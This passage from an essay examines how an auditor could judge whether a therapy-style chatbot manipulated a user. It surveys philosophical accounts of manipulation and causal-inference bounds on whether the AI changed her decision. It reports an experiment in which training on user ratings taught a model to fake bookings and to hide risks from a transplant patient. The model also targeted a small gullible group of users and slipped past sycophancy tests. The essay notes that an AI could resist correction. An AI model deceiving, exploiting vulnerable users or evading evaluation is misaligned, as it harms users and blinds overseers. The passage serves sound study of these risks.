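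The rest of version 3 is harder to classify. Dana can see each remark about waiting lists or tired friends, but she may not notice that the chatbot has discouraged every human option for three weeks. She could find the pattern by rereading everything and looking for it, but it is unclear whether this counts as "easily". Radim Belohrad proposes that the manipulator hides an intention, while the influence itself can be visible. His account fits version 3 better if Dana thinks the chatbot is there to help her recover and the company built it to keep her talking, but it still doesn't cover the teenager.

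### Trickery

Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation has shaped much of the later discussion. He starts from ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what the person believes she has reason to do, and emotions should make the most important features of a situation stand out. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner 2024) states the resulting definition roughly as follows: A manipulates R if and only if A intentionally influences R's beliefs, desires or emotions so that they conform less closely than they otherwise would to what A considers ideal for R.

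The standard example is Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless jealousy. The lie about Dana's symptoms is also a clear case, if someone intended it. This account can also explain how true statements can be manipulative. Waiting lists may really be long, but if the chatbot keeps mentioning them and never says that some therapists have no list, Dana gives them more attention than they deserve.

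Noggle included the odd phrase "what A considers ideal" because reasonable people disagree about which emotions a situation calls for, and because an influencer often can't know the other person's ideals. He accepts that a racist who sincerely thinks racial fear is appropriate isn't manipulating people by stirring it up. Werner imagines Egon, a narcissist convinced that other people are in their ideal condition when they serve his interests. Under Noggle's definition, Egon can deceive people without manipulating them.

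Suppose the people who built the chatbot in version 3 sincerely believe that therapists are overrated and friends unreliable. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, they did not manipulate Dana, and an auditor who discovered their sincerity would have to drop the charge. Jason Hanna avoids this by asking whether the induced beliefs and emotions are objectively faulty. An auditor could then compare the chatbot's statements with published waiting times and a clinician's assessment, though people would still disagree about how much fear is appropriate. Anne Barnhill mostly follows Noggle but adds that the faulty state typically isn't, or in the circumstances probably isn't, in the person's interest. This makes it less clear whether a chatbot that exaggerates to get a seriously ill person to a doctor is manipulating them.

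Trickery includes the guilt trip in version 3, because guilt about leaving a chatbot for the evening is presumably misplaced. It doesn't include plain nagging, which can wear someone down without giving her any false beliefs.

### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King give a medical example in their 1986 book on informed consent. A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced the drug is the best course, but he feels intimidated and agrees because this seems likely to improve their relationship. The patient could have refused without overwhelming difficulty, though it would have been awkward. Faden and her co-authors place this kind of manipulation between persuasion and coercion.

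People often get each other to seek help in much the same way as the doctor did. A wife might tell her husband she will be upset if he cancels his appointment. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver argue that pressure becomes manipulative when the influencer's main aim shifts from convincing the other person in good faith to engineering his agreement. The wife may well still be trying to convince her husband. Similarly, if Dana asked the chatbot to nag her until she booked, it is pressuring her at her own request.

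Not all manipulation is pressure, because a lie can manipulate someone without pressuring them. Most proponents of the pressure account accept this and claim only that non-coercive pressure is one form of manipulation.

### Failing to track reasons

Moti Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the victim still reasons well. In Massimo Renzo's more detailed account, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that the person either fails to do what they have reason to do or does it for the wrong reason.

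The last clause is useful for version 2. Dana sleeps badly and feels low, so she may have good reasons to see a therapist. But if she booked because the chatbot made up how severe her symptoms were, it manipulated her into doing something sensible. Renzo can also explain why she felt that she was thinking the decision through, since she was in fact doing so and the company used her thinking to get its referral.

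The difficulty is deciding which reasons count. In version 3, Dana's health may give her a reason to see a therapist, while her settled preferences may give her a reason to stay with the chatbot. An auditor who counts only what is good for her health will find manipulation more readily than one who starts from what she would want after careful thought.

### Definitions that combine accounts

Some clear cases of manipulation involve trickery and others involve pressure, so several philosophers count either as manipulation. In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined it as deceiving someone or playing on a supposed weakness. By his definition, version 2 is manipulation because it involves deception, and version 3 is too if the chatbot plays on Dana's loneliness. An either-or definition covers more cases than one based on a single feature, but it doesn't explain why two such different things both count as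 manipulation.

In 2025 Noggle proposed that trickery and pressure both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure gets someone to act against their better judgement. Dana makes the second kind of mistake if guilt makes her stay when she thinks she ought to ring her sister. The doctor's patient fits less well, because he might sensibly judge that staying on good terms with his doctor is worth accepting a prescription he doubts.

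Shlomo Cohen gives up on a strict definition and argues that cases of manipulation resemble one another in features that come in degrees, such as exploiting vulnerabilities, lack of transparency, and departure from what people expect in the situation. Barnhill suggests that for many practical purposes it is enough to name the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. An auditor would do well to take her advice, because someone can check whether a chatbot called mild symptoms severe, whereas calling the chatbot manipulative is likely to start an argument about what the word means.

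### Emotional appeals and framing

Urging someone to get help usually involves some emotion. In version 1 the chatbot might write, "You've slept four hours a night for three weeks, and that isn't something you have to put up with." This could alarm Dana a little and also give her hope. If her sleep is that bad, the alarm helps her see her situation accurately, and by Noggle's standard it may bring her emotions closer to the ideal, since someone too low to care about her own health may give it too little weight. "People who ignore this end up losing everything" is different, because it is meant to cause far more fear than anything the chatbot knows about her would justify.

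Timing also matters. A booking link sent at three in the morning, just after Dana has written that she can't bear another night, may get her to act on a feeling that would have passed by breakfast. That is the right moment to send it if she is in danger, but if she has a mild sleep problem and the link leads to the clinic that pays for referrals, it looks more like an attempt to take advantage of her distress.

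Keith Dowding, writing about persuasion in democratic politics, proposes a stricter rule: persuaders shouldn't appeal to emotions they don't share. This rule would make a chatbot's "I'm worried about you" suspect even in version 1, unless the system is in some sense worried. Ruling out every such phrase would probably be excessive. Still, the chatbot could tell Dana that her sleep has got worse each week, which gives her the same reason without the doubtful claim.

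Framing is a related problem because there is often no neutral way to present information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 out of 100 people in Dana's position improve with therapy. The chatbot can say that 60 improve or that 40 don't, and if it says both, one has to come first. Some defenders of nudges conclude that choosing a frame deliberately is not manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a crowded subway car. Passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't entitle one of them to bump a rival for a job out of the door to make him late for the interview.

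Susser and colleagues ask whether a nudge is hidden and whether it exploits a weakness or tries to correct one. If Dana tends to assume that nothing will help her, leading with the 60 may correct this, while leading with the 40 would exploit it. An auditor can also compare how the chatbot frames different options. If it always gives failure rates for therapists and success stories for itself, its framing depends on whose product it is describing.

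### Manipulation that nobody planned

The manipulators discussed so far have had a plan, but training can produce similar behaviour in a model without anyone asking for it. In an experiment by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to fake bookings and to single out a small group of users.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and behaved well in almost all their tests. Other language models wrote the opening situations, played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the model to produce more like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated. They did this in four settings: therapy-like conversations, bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on.

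The advice setting is closest to Dana's situation, because the simulated users hadn't made up their minds. If they took the harmful step, they had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. It told a transplant patient who was unsure about his immunosuppressant that missing one dose probably wouldn't make much difference.

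In the therapy setting, the model also received notes about each user's character. Two test conversations contained the same message from Mateo, who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. The model encouraged him to look for the causes of his anger when the notes described him as independent, but when they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and his wife and told him to assert his dominance. Only 2% of the users in this model's training were open to such exploitation. An auditor who tried the chatbot from an ordinary account might therefore see nothing wrong.

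The obvious remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training material, made little difference to the harmful behaviour. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them. When a ticket search failed, for instance, it told someone interested in a film festival that reading so many subtitles could be tiring.

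Standard tests could also mislead. On one measure of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, the model scored 0.14 before training and 0.13 after learning to target the 2%. A therapy model trained with added safety data scored 0.06, an apparent improvement, but remained harmful in the setting where it was trained.

The experiment doesn't reproduce the slow steering over three weeks in version 3. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm than training over one or two.

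### Whether it counts without an intention

The definitions from Susser and colleagues and from Noggle both require intent. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, a paper on social media feeds, Graff (2025) considers whether the company, its employees or the algorithm could have that intent, and finds none of the three satisfactory. Philosophers dispute whether a company can have intentions of its own, and its public statements are poor evidence of them. Each employee may have had no such intent, even if the company as a whole could have foreseen the result. Whether an algorithm can have intentions is even more controversial.

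Some philosophers think manipulation does not require a deliberate plan. Marcia Baron thinks it is enough to try to get someone to do what one wants while being reckless about the means. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts are a way of making them feel guilty, though Joan does not consciously intend this.

Pepp and her co-authors, whom Graff quotes, consider why the behaviour occurs rather than the mental state behind it. In their view, something can be manipulation only if it happens partly because it tends to have that influence. Graff gives the example of Alice, who feels insecure after looking at photos of her friends' parties. Her friend Brandon happens to invite her to a concert just then. He would have invited her anyway, so her insecurity doesn't explain the invitation. But if a feed shows her the photos just before an advertisement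 for tickets because this order gets more clicks from people like her, the order's effect on her does explain why the feed uses it. The transplant advice in the experiment also meets this condition, since the model gave it because similar advice had earned better ratings.

Graff objects that usually nobody can explain why a complex learned system produced a particular output. That is a fair worry about a single message, but an auditor with access to the developer's models could check for a general tendency by comparing versions from before and after a round of training, as Williams and colleagues did.

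Klenk (2022) argues in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* that the fault in manipulation is that the manipulator doesn't care about reasons. He chooses a method because it works, not because it reveals reasons to the other person. Klenk compares this to what Harry Frankfurt calls bullshit, talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Iago plans everything carefully, but he doesn't care whether Othello sees the reasons he really has. Klenk originally called this carelessness, and argued in *(Online) Manipulation* that careless influence can be quite open. In *Rethinking Manipulation* he prefers "indifference", because "carelessness" suggested laziness.

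This describes a system trained purely on approval very well, but it may apply too broadly. If developers train the honest chatbot in version 1 on the same ratings, it may recommend a therapist only because users like the suggestion. It would be just as indifferent as the chatbot in version 3, and its good advice would count as manipulation. To avoid that result, an auditor would have to find something in the training or instructions that favoured accurate and relevant answers even when users didn't like them.

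Klenk also separates what the manipulator does from what happens to the victim. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way, whoever or whatever caused it. Othello could therefore complain about how he came to believe Iago's story even if it turned out to be true. Dana could complain for the same reason in version 2 if her symptoms later proved to be severe. To apply this test, the auditor would first have to say what a chatbot, or the company behind it, owes her.

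Graff focuses on risk instead of manipulation. He argues that influence is wrong if it predictably puts someone's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, unless other considerations outweigh this. He compares it to exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong even if nobody can prove that it caused a particular cancer. He takes autonomy to require being able to act on considerations that really are reasons, and making decisions that fit one's wider commitments. Someone who visits a dentist for pain relief, unaware that the dentist bribed his way through dental school, is wrong about having a good reason to go. Dana is in a similar position in version 2. In version 3, her decision may not fit her commitments if she had planned to see more of her friends and now spends those evenings with the chatbot.

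This approach suits a regulator, who has to decide whether a product is acceptable. It only partly addresses Dana's case, because a company can expose thousands of users to an unacceptable risk without affecting her decision.

A structural view focuses even less on the individual case. If a few companies decide how millions of people hear about therapy, and only they can measure the results, they hold power that the public may have good reason to limit, even if the influence on each person is slight and she has no serious complaint about it. Steering people slightly away from human help could change how many people in a country see a therapist, with little effect on any one person. No audit of a single decision would detect this, and a political community should decide how to distribute such power.

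### Doubts about the line itself

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) doubts that anyone can draw a principled line between manipulation and good counsel. He works on how to give future AI systems safe goals and wants a definition precise enough to build into a system far more capable than people.

Byrnes argues that people intuitively picture a self whose wishes arise within it, without an earlier cause. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the action to Bob's will and conclude that Bob used Ahmed as an instrument. If Ahmed presses it because he wants to, they trace the action only as far as Ahmed. But Ahmed's wishes also have causes, including his biology, his circumstances and what other people have told him. Byrnes concludes that the intuitive distinction depends on a starting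 point that doesn't exist. He adds that people tend to say "counsel" when they like an interaction and "manipulation" when they don't.

This matters more as a system gets better at predicting people. If it can foresee how Dana will respond to each thing it might tell her, then whatever it says, her decision looks to it like the result of its own choice of words. Byrnes fears that an AI that wanted to avoid manipulation, but also wanted a particular outcome, would slowly move people towards that outcome and regard this as helpful advice. People already do much the same when they call their own influence inspiration or leadership.

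He considers several repairs, including a comparison with what the person would want if the AI did nothing. The most promising for an audit is to ask whether the system is optimised to make the person want a particular result. A system that passes may still give her relevant information, and she may change her mind, but nothing in the system favours one result. Version 1 could pass. Version 2 fails if the system favours the paying clinic, and version 3 fails if it favours her staying.

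Byrnes thinks this matches the intuition well but rejects it for his own purpose. He wants AI to explain new and difficult things to people, and he doesn't believe it can do so without caring whether they understand, because it has to notice their confusion and look for a better explanation. Changing people's beliefs also tends to change their desires.

One commenter suggests that the system could aim to help people fully understand the evidence and let them draw their own conclusions. Good doctors try to do this: they explain an operation, check that the patient has understood, and accept her refusal. An auditor can check whether the chatbot did the same in its conversations with Dana. Once she understands what therapy involves and has said no, a chatbot whose only goal is her understanding has no reason to keep pushing, unless something has changed.

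Max Harms, whose proposal Byrnes had criticised, replied by distinguishing plans from basic values. Telling someone that a shop is closed changes her plan to go there, while telling her intense stories about the suffering of pigs may change how much she cares about pigs. Harms wants to prevent the second kind of change. Byrnes then conceded that he may have overstated his criticism, though he still doesn't know how to build such a distinction into the kind of AI he studies. Accurate waiting times affect Dana's plans, but three weeks of hearing that friends get tired of listening could affect how much she values having friends to talk to. The chatbot would need a stronger justification for that kind of influence.

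Another commenter proposes checking whether the outcome depends on the listener. A system that aims to make everyone want pink ponies will adapt its arguments to each person, but they will all end up wanting the same thing. Honest counsel leads different people to different conclusions. Identical conclusions are a useful warning sign, although sometimes the facts justify them, since almost everyone with crushing chest pain should hear the same advice.

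Consent is less useful for telling manipulation from persuasion than one might expect. One commenter says that because people agree to therapy and coaching, influence that might otherwise look manipulative is acceptable there. Another replies that a fair number of these people later feel manipulated by their therapist or coach anyway.

Byrnes needs a definition that holds up while a very capable system looks for ways around it. An auditor needs much less, because an auditor judges a finished series of conversations and can leave borderline cases undecided. One reminder a month isn't nagging and twenty a day is, even though no exact number marks the boundary. A lie about Dana's symptoms is still a lie whatever the truth about free will. Byrnes's argument is stronger in version 3. If ordinary, truthful conversation gradually changed what Dana values, there may be no further fact that settles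 whether this was counsel or manipulation.

Auditors should also be suspicious of their own approval. Most will think that therapy is good for people like Dana, so they will see a push towards it as advice but an equally hard push away from it as manipulation. They can guard against this by imagining the same tactics used to push in the opposite direction.

### What an auditor can look for

An auditor doesn't have to choose between these accounts, because each suggests something to check.

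| Account | Questions about Dana's case |
|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Did anything affect her that she had no chance to notice and think about? |
| Hidden influence | What did the company know about its purpose or payments that she didn't, and how easily could she have found out? |
| Trickery | Which statements were false or exaggerated, and which relevant facts never came up? |
| Pressure | How often did the chatbot return to the subject after she said no? How did it respond when she wanted to leave? |
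| Tracking reasons | When she mentioned a new fact, such as sleeping better or having less money, did the advice change? |
| Indifference to reasons | Did the training or instructions reward accuracy, or only ratings, bookings and time spent talking? |
| Explanation by effect | Did this behaviour become more common after training that rewarded its results? |
| Risk to autonomy | What could the company have foreseen, and what did it do about it? |
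| Optimising for what she ends up wanting | Do users with different needs keep arriving at the same choice? |

An auditor who has Dana's copy of the conversations and a clinician's assessment can answer most of the questions about trickery and pressure. That may be enough for version 2. In version 3 every sentence may be true, so the judgment depends much more on what the developer trained the system to do, and the auditor will need the developer's records to determine that.

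## Whether the person would have decided the same without the AI

Suppose the auditor can show that the chatbot in version 2 made up how severe Dana's symptoms were. The company may answer that this made no difference, because Dana was sleeping so badly that she would have booked a therapist anyway. To check, the auditor applies the difference test by asking whether Dana would have decided otherwise without the AI's influence. Courts sometimes call a question of this form the "but for" test. Someone first has to judge what "without" means, and even then nobody can observe what would have happened.

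### Without the AI, but with what in its place

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) gives the example of Ann, who takes two aspirins for a headache and recovers. She might instead have taken no aspirin, three aspirins or two paracetamol tablets, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head. Whether the aspirins cured her has no definite answer until someone chooses which of these alternatives to compare them with. An auditor of Dana's decision has to make the same kind of choice, from at least five alternatives.

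| Baseline | What the auditor imagines | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | Dana never opens the chatbot | Everything it contributed, including the evenings it took up |
| Silent AI | She types the same worries and gets no reply | The replies, apart from any effect of writing things down |
| Neutral AI | It answers her questions accurately and recommends nothing | The encouragement, exaggeration or steering |
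| Search engine | She looks up the same questions herself | The conversation, as opposed to the information |
| Friend | She tells her sister instead | Advice from a chatbot, as opposed to advice from someone who knows her |

If the AI had stayed silent, Dana might have seen three weeks of her own complaints on the screen and booked an appointment the next morning. If she would have done nothing on her own but her sister would have called the therapist for her, the company and its critics could both be right when the company says the chatbot made no difference compared with her sister and the critics say it changed the outcome compared with no conversation.

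The decision also has to be defined precisely. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a lawsuit by more than three thousand women who said that Pfizer's drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. For any one of them, the comparison could be with taking no drug, taking half the dose, or taking it for two years instead of three. The outcome could be diabetes at any time or diabetes within a year of stopping. In Dana's case, the outcome could be booking at all, booking that month, or booking at that clinic.

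The auditor also has to decide what else would have been different without the AI. Dawid and Musio give the example of US states that sued tobacco companies over health costs, arguing that the companies had hidden the dangers of smoking. If the companies had disclosed the dangers, people would have given up smoking and lived longer, which might have cost the health services more. The states' claim seems to require a world in which people were healthier but lived just as long, even though the companies' silence affected how long people lived. Dawid and Musio conclude that the choice of what to hold fixed is "a matter of imagination rather than science".

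A similar problem arises in version 3, where Dana calls her friends less and less. If the auditor removes the chatbot but keeps the calls rare, nobody is around to suggest a therapist, whereas if the calls resume, a friend might well suggest one. Since the chatbot may have caused the drop in calls, it seems fairer to let them resume.

The complaint is usually the best guide to the baseline. If the complaint is that the chatbot lied, the auditor should compare it with the same chatbot telling the truth. If the complaint is that the company should never have offered the product to people in Dana's state, the right comparison is with no chatbot and whatever she would have done instead. The auditor should choose the baseline before seeing any results, because choosing it afterwards would make it possible to reach almost any conclusion.

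### Comparing her with someone the AI left alone

*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* recounts that Max Harms wanted a formal way to discourage an AI from manipulating people, but acknowledged in 2024 that he couldn't define the difference between manipulation and good counsel. As a stopgap, he proposed penalising both. Any difference between a person's values and what those values would be if the AI did nothing would count against the AI.

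Harms himself recognized the penalty's main drawback, that it would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thinks this understates the problem, because plainly true information also changes what people want. In version 1, Dana wants an appointment after learning that treatment often helps with poor sleep and low mood. Compared with a chatbot that did nothing, the honest chatbot could have changed what she wanted as much as the lying one.

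Under Harms's distinction between plans and basic values, Dana's decision in version 1 counts as her own, since she wanted to feel better all along. But so does her decision in version 2, because the lie about her symptoms changed only her plan. A baseline that tracks only values will therefore miss most ordinary deception.

A chatbot that stays silent for three weeks is also a strange basis for comparison. Suppose advertisements had half persuaded Dana to buy sleeping tablets she didn't need, and the chatbot talked her out of it. Compared with silence, this protection looks like interference. And if the chatbot had been silent, she would probably have opened another one by the second evening, perhaps a worse one. The auditor can avoid some of these problems by imagining silence for a single evening. That may be enough to judge the effect of a booking link that arrived on a particular night,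 but in version 3 no single evening mattered much.

Kanwal and Tran propose a more tolerant rule that allows a limited amount of influence. At each time *t*, the designer measures the distance between the preferences expected under the system's actual policy π and those expected under a baseline policy π₀. The rule caps the cumulative influence at *B* and the shift in any single step at δ_max. They add that the right baseline depends on cultural and developmental context. A sixteen-year-old's preferences would have changed a good deal over a year anyway, so comparing them with her preferences at the start would count the effects of growing up as the system's influence.

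An auditor could use such a limit to detect a large effect on Dana, but not to judge whether the effect was objectionable, because an important truth can exceed the limit and a small lie can stay within it.

Any of these comparisons also requires an estimate of how the person would have developed under the baseline. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) separates this from the easier task of predicting a user's future preferences. Records of past interactions all come from the system the user actually had, so a method that predicts well from them can't readily estimate how the user would have changed with a different system from the first day. The paper proposes estimating what the user was like at the start, then predicting how they would have developed under the alternative system. For Dana, the best evidence of her starting point would be her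 first few messages and whatever she did before them. A company with thousands of similar users could make a reasonable attempt at this, but she might fairly object that the result describes the company's model rather than her.

### What she would conclude after ideal reflection

As another baseline, Byrnes considers what the person would eventually work out on her own, given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. By this standard, an AI is giving counsel if it pushes her towards that conclusion and manipulating her if it pushes her away from it. This deals with the objection about true information, because if Dana would have discovered by herself that treatment helps, the chatbot in version 1 only led her to discover it sooner.

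Byrnes lists several difficulties, though he admits he hasn't thought about them much. It isn't clear that unlimited reflection has a definite result. A person with infinite time might go mad, and someone would have to say when she should have stopped. Some people might reflect forever without reaching true beliefs, or reach conclusions that nobody would be happy with. An AI that served a person's imagined future conclusions might also resist correction from the person she is now.

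More practically, nobody can consult the Dana who has finished reflecting, so an auditor will be tempted to assume that she shares the auditor's view.

The baseline also gives the wrong answer in an important case. Suppose that Dana does need a therapist and would have realised this after long reflection. The lie in version 2 pushed her towards the right conclusion, so it counts as counsel under this baseline. That is wrong because the baseline depends only on which conclusion she reached, while the complaint is about how the chatbot led her to it.

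A narrower, more useful question is what Dana would have decided after a week with accurate information, decent sleep and someone sensible to talk to. The answer is still a guess, but her sister or her doctor could help inform it.

### Why no one can observe the other Dana

Suppose the auditor settles on the honest chatbot as the baseline. The auditor then needs to know whether Dana books after talking to the lying chatbot and whether she books after talking to the honest one. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Dana talked to the lying chatbot and booked, so the auditor knows the first outcome but can't observe the second, because she can't live through the same three weeks again without knowing what she knows now. Dawid, Musio and Murtas, citing Paul Holland (1986), call this the fundamental problem of statistical causality.

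An AI's influence is easier to measure in groups than in individuals. Researchers can take 200 people with similar troubles and randomly assign each to one of two chatbots. The assignment doesn't depend on how badly anyone sleeps or how keen they are on therapy, so with enough people the two groups will be much alike at the start. If 30% of one group book an appointment and 20% of the other do, the average effect of using the first chatbot instead of the second is about 10 percentage points. No one used both chatbots, but each group's booking rate is roughly what the other's would have been if they had swapped.

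Researchers often can't make people talk to a chatbot for three weeks and can only invite them to. Dawid and Musio describe trials that randomly choose whom to encourage, then let people do as they like. In an invented example, half the invited people use the chatbot, nobody else can, and the booking rate is 25% among those invited and 20% among the rest. If the invitation affects bookings only through chatbot use, the 5-point difference comes entirely from the half who used the chatbot, so it raised their booking rate by 10 points on average.

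In the Lipitor case, the women had to prove both that the drug can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court would consider the general claim only for the highest dose, and in the two cases selected for closer attention it found that the plaintiffs had not established the specific claim. Dawid and Musio point out that attribution involves an unusual kind of uncertainty. Before Ann takes the aspirin, she doesn't know whether her headache will go, but she can learn the odds from a clinical trial. Afterwards, she knows that she took it and that the headache went, but she doesn't know whether the two were connected and can't find out from any later event.

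There may be no fact about whether Dana would have booked without the lie. In one of the models that Dawid and Musio describe, chance operates separately in the actual world and the imagined one. Dana may have booked on a Thursday partly because the neighbours were quiet and she had the energy to fill in a form. If her chance of booking without the lie was 40%, the probability that the lie made the difference is 60%, and even complete knowledge of her character wouldn't settle whether it did.

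### From a group's average to one person's probability

The quantity an auditor wants is the probability of necessity: the probability that someone who was under the influence and took the decision would not have taken it without the influence. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), show what a randomized experiment can establish about it. Let p₁ be the share of people who take the decision under the influence and p₀ the share who take it without. If chance decided who was exposed, the probability of necessity (PN) lies within these bounds:

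max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀) / p₁)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of people like Dana book after talking to the chatbot and 20% book without it. The lower bound is (0.3 − 0.2)/0.3, or one third. The upper bound is (1 − 0.2)/0.3, which is more than 1, so it is capped at 1. Of the people who booked after talking to the chatbot, between a third and all of them would not have booked without it.

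The range is so wide because an average effect of 10 points can come about in different ways. Each person belongs to one of four groups, depending on what she would do with the chatbot and what she would do without it. These are the two extreme ways to divide 100 people that fit the experiment:

| What the person would do | If the chatbot puts nobody off | If it puts off as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
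| Book either way | 20 | 0 |
| Book only with the chatbot | 10 | 30 |
| Book only without the chatbot | 0 | 20 |
| Not book either way | 70 | 50 |

In both columns, 30 people book with the chatbot and 20 book without it. In the first column, 10 of the 30, or one third, would not have booked without the chatbot. In the second, none of the 30 would have, but the chatbot also deterred 20 other people who would have booked without it. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it never shows what the same person would do both with and without the chatbot.

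If the auditor can assume that the chatbot discourages nobody from seeking help, the answer is exactly one third. This kind of assumption may be reasonable for a drug that can only do harm. It is riskier for advice, because some people who hear three times in a week that they should see a therapist will become less willing to go.

Now suppose that 30% of people book with the chatbot and 30% book without it. The average effect is zero, but the bounds are 0 and 1, because the chatbot may have affected nobody, or it may have persuaded 30 people in every 100 and put off 30 others. A zero average effect therefore doesn't rule out that the chatbot changed Dana's decision.

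Some results are more informative. If 80% would book without the chatbot and 90% book with it, only 20 people in 100 wouldn't have booked without it, so it can have made the difference for at most 20 of the 90 who booked, or 22%. The lower bound is above one half when the influence more than doubles the share of people who decide. In Ann's trial, 30% recovered with aspirin and 12% without, so the probability that the aspirin cured her is at least 60%. A smaller increase doesn't show that the influence probably made no difference, though people are tempted to read it that way.

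Tian and Pearl prove that the bounds are sharp, meaning that no analysis of the same data can narrow them without further assumptions. Their formulas cover yes-or-no decisions, but Dana could book at the paying clinic, book elsewhere, stay with the chatbot or do nothing. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) proves that a recent set of formulas gives the narrowest possible range for any number of options.

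### Narrowing the range

More information about the person can help a great deal. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds from measured characteristics of the people studied. Suppose the invented 100 people include 50 who had already looked up therapists before they opened the chatbot and 50 who hadn't. In the first group, 20 book with the chatbot and 20 without it. In the second, 10 book with it and nobody books without it. The totals are still 30 and 20. But for someone in the second group who booked, the probability of necessity is 1, because nobody in that group books without the chatbot. For someone in the first group, the range is still 0 to 1. An auditor would therefore want to know what Dana had been searching for the month before.

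It also matters that Dana chose to use the chatbot, whereas people in an experiment are assigned to it at random. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over Mr. A, who chose to take a drug and died. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 people died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, which taken alone suggests a probability of only 12.5% that the drug was to blame. Among people who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 users and 28 of the 1,000 non-users died. Combining the two sets of data raises the probability to 100%. The trial's estimate is that 1.4% of everyone would die without the drug, and the non-users who died already account for that 1.4% (28 of 2,000), so none of the people who chose the drug would have died without it.

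The same reasoning works for Dana. In the trial, 30% book with the chatbot and 20% without. Suppose that in ordinary life half of 100 people choose to use it, and that 12 of the 50 users and 18 of the 50 non-users book. Without any chatbot, 20 of the 100 would book. The 18 non-users are among those 20, so only 2 of the users would have booked without it. The chatbot therefore made the difference for at least 10 of the 12 users who booked, or 83%. From the trial alone, we could conclude only that it made the difference for at least a third.

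The calculation works only if the people in the trial come from the same population as those in ordinary life, so an auditor who has only a trial should be careful about applying its results to someone who sought the chatbot out. Dawid, Musio and Murtas note that an onlooker who sees Ann reach for the aspirin can infer that her headache is bad. Similarly, a person who types to a chatbot about her sleep every night for three weeks probably differs from the average insomniac.

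The steps between the chatbot's suggestion and the decision are another source of evidence. Perhaps the chatbot mentioned the clinic, and Dana opened the link, read the page, came back to it the next day and then booked. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (Dawid, Humphreys and Musio, 2019) shows that such a trail can prove surprisingly little about whether the chatbot was responsible. In the paper's example, a medicine raises the share of healthy children from one third to two thirds, so the probability that it helped a particular healthy child is between 50% and 100%. If researchers then observe any number of similar intermediate steps, and every one went as expected, the lower bound may rise only to 58%, because each step might have gone the same way anyway.

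Knowing how a process works can tell researchers more than knowing many of its steps. Suppose a child can get a medicine only if a doctor prescribes it, and the medicine cures everyone who would otherwise be ill. Once the researchers know that the child took it, the probability that the prescription was responsible is exactly two thirds. In this example, no observations along a single chain of causes could give a higher lower bound on that probability.

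An auditor can sometimes rule out a chatbot's influence by finding that a necessary step never happened. If the chatbot could only have led Dana to the clinic through a link, and she never opened it, then the chatbot didn't lead her there. Conversation records may therefore be better for ruling out influence than for proving it, provided that the auditor has thought of every way the chatbot could have influenced her.

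### When the answer leaves the matter open

Suppose the auditor learns for certain that Dana would not have booked without the chatbot. In version 1, this could be because it told her that her insurance covers eight sessions of therapy, when she had always assumed she couldn't afford one. Learning this changed her decision, and there is nothing wrong with that. Most good advice is like this, since there would be little point in giving it if it never changed what anyone did.

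A manipulated person might also have made the same decision without the manipulation. In version 2, Dana's sister may have been planning to visit on Sunday and refuse to leave until Dana had made an appointment. Dana would then have booked that week even if the chatbot hadn't lied. But she booked on Thursday because of the lie, and it was still a lie whatever her sister had planned. The company may owe her less compensation because she would have ended up with a therapist anyway, but it can't claim that it left her to decide for herself.

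The question is harder to answer if the chatbot and Dana's sister both influence her on the same day and either would have been enough to make her book. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If the auditor imagines removing only one influence, Dana still books because of the other, so neither seems to have made a difference and the decision would have no outside cause. The auditor can respond by imagining both removed, which shows that together they made a difference, and then looking at what Dana was thinking about when she filled in the form.

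The opposite can happen when both influences are needed. Perhaps the chatbot's lie alarmed Dana, but she would have done nothing without her sister's offer of a lift. Then the lie and the offer each made the difference. Dawid, Musio and Murtas make this point about Ted, a smoker who lives on a polluted road and develops lung cancer. Both smoking and pollution can have caused his cancer, and the probabilities for the two can add up to more than 100%. So the question of what percentage of Dana's decision was the AI's may have no answer.

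In Harry Frankfurt's best-known example, from 1969, Black wants Jones to do something and is ready to step in if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never has to step in. Frankfurt argued that Jones is responsible for what he did even though he couldn't have done otherwise.

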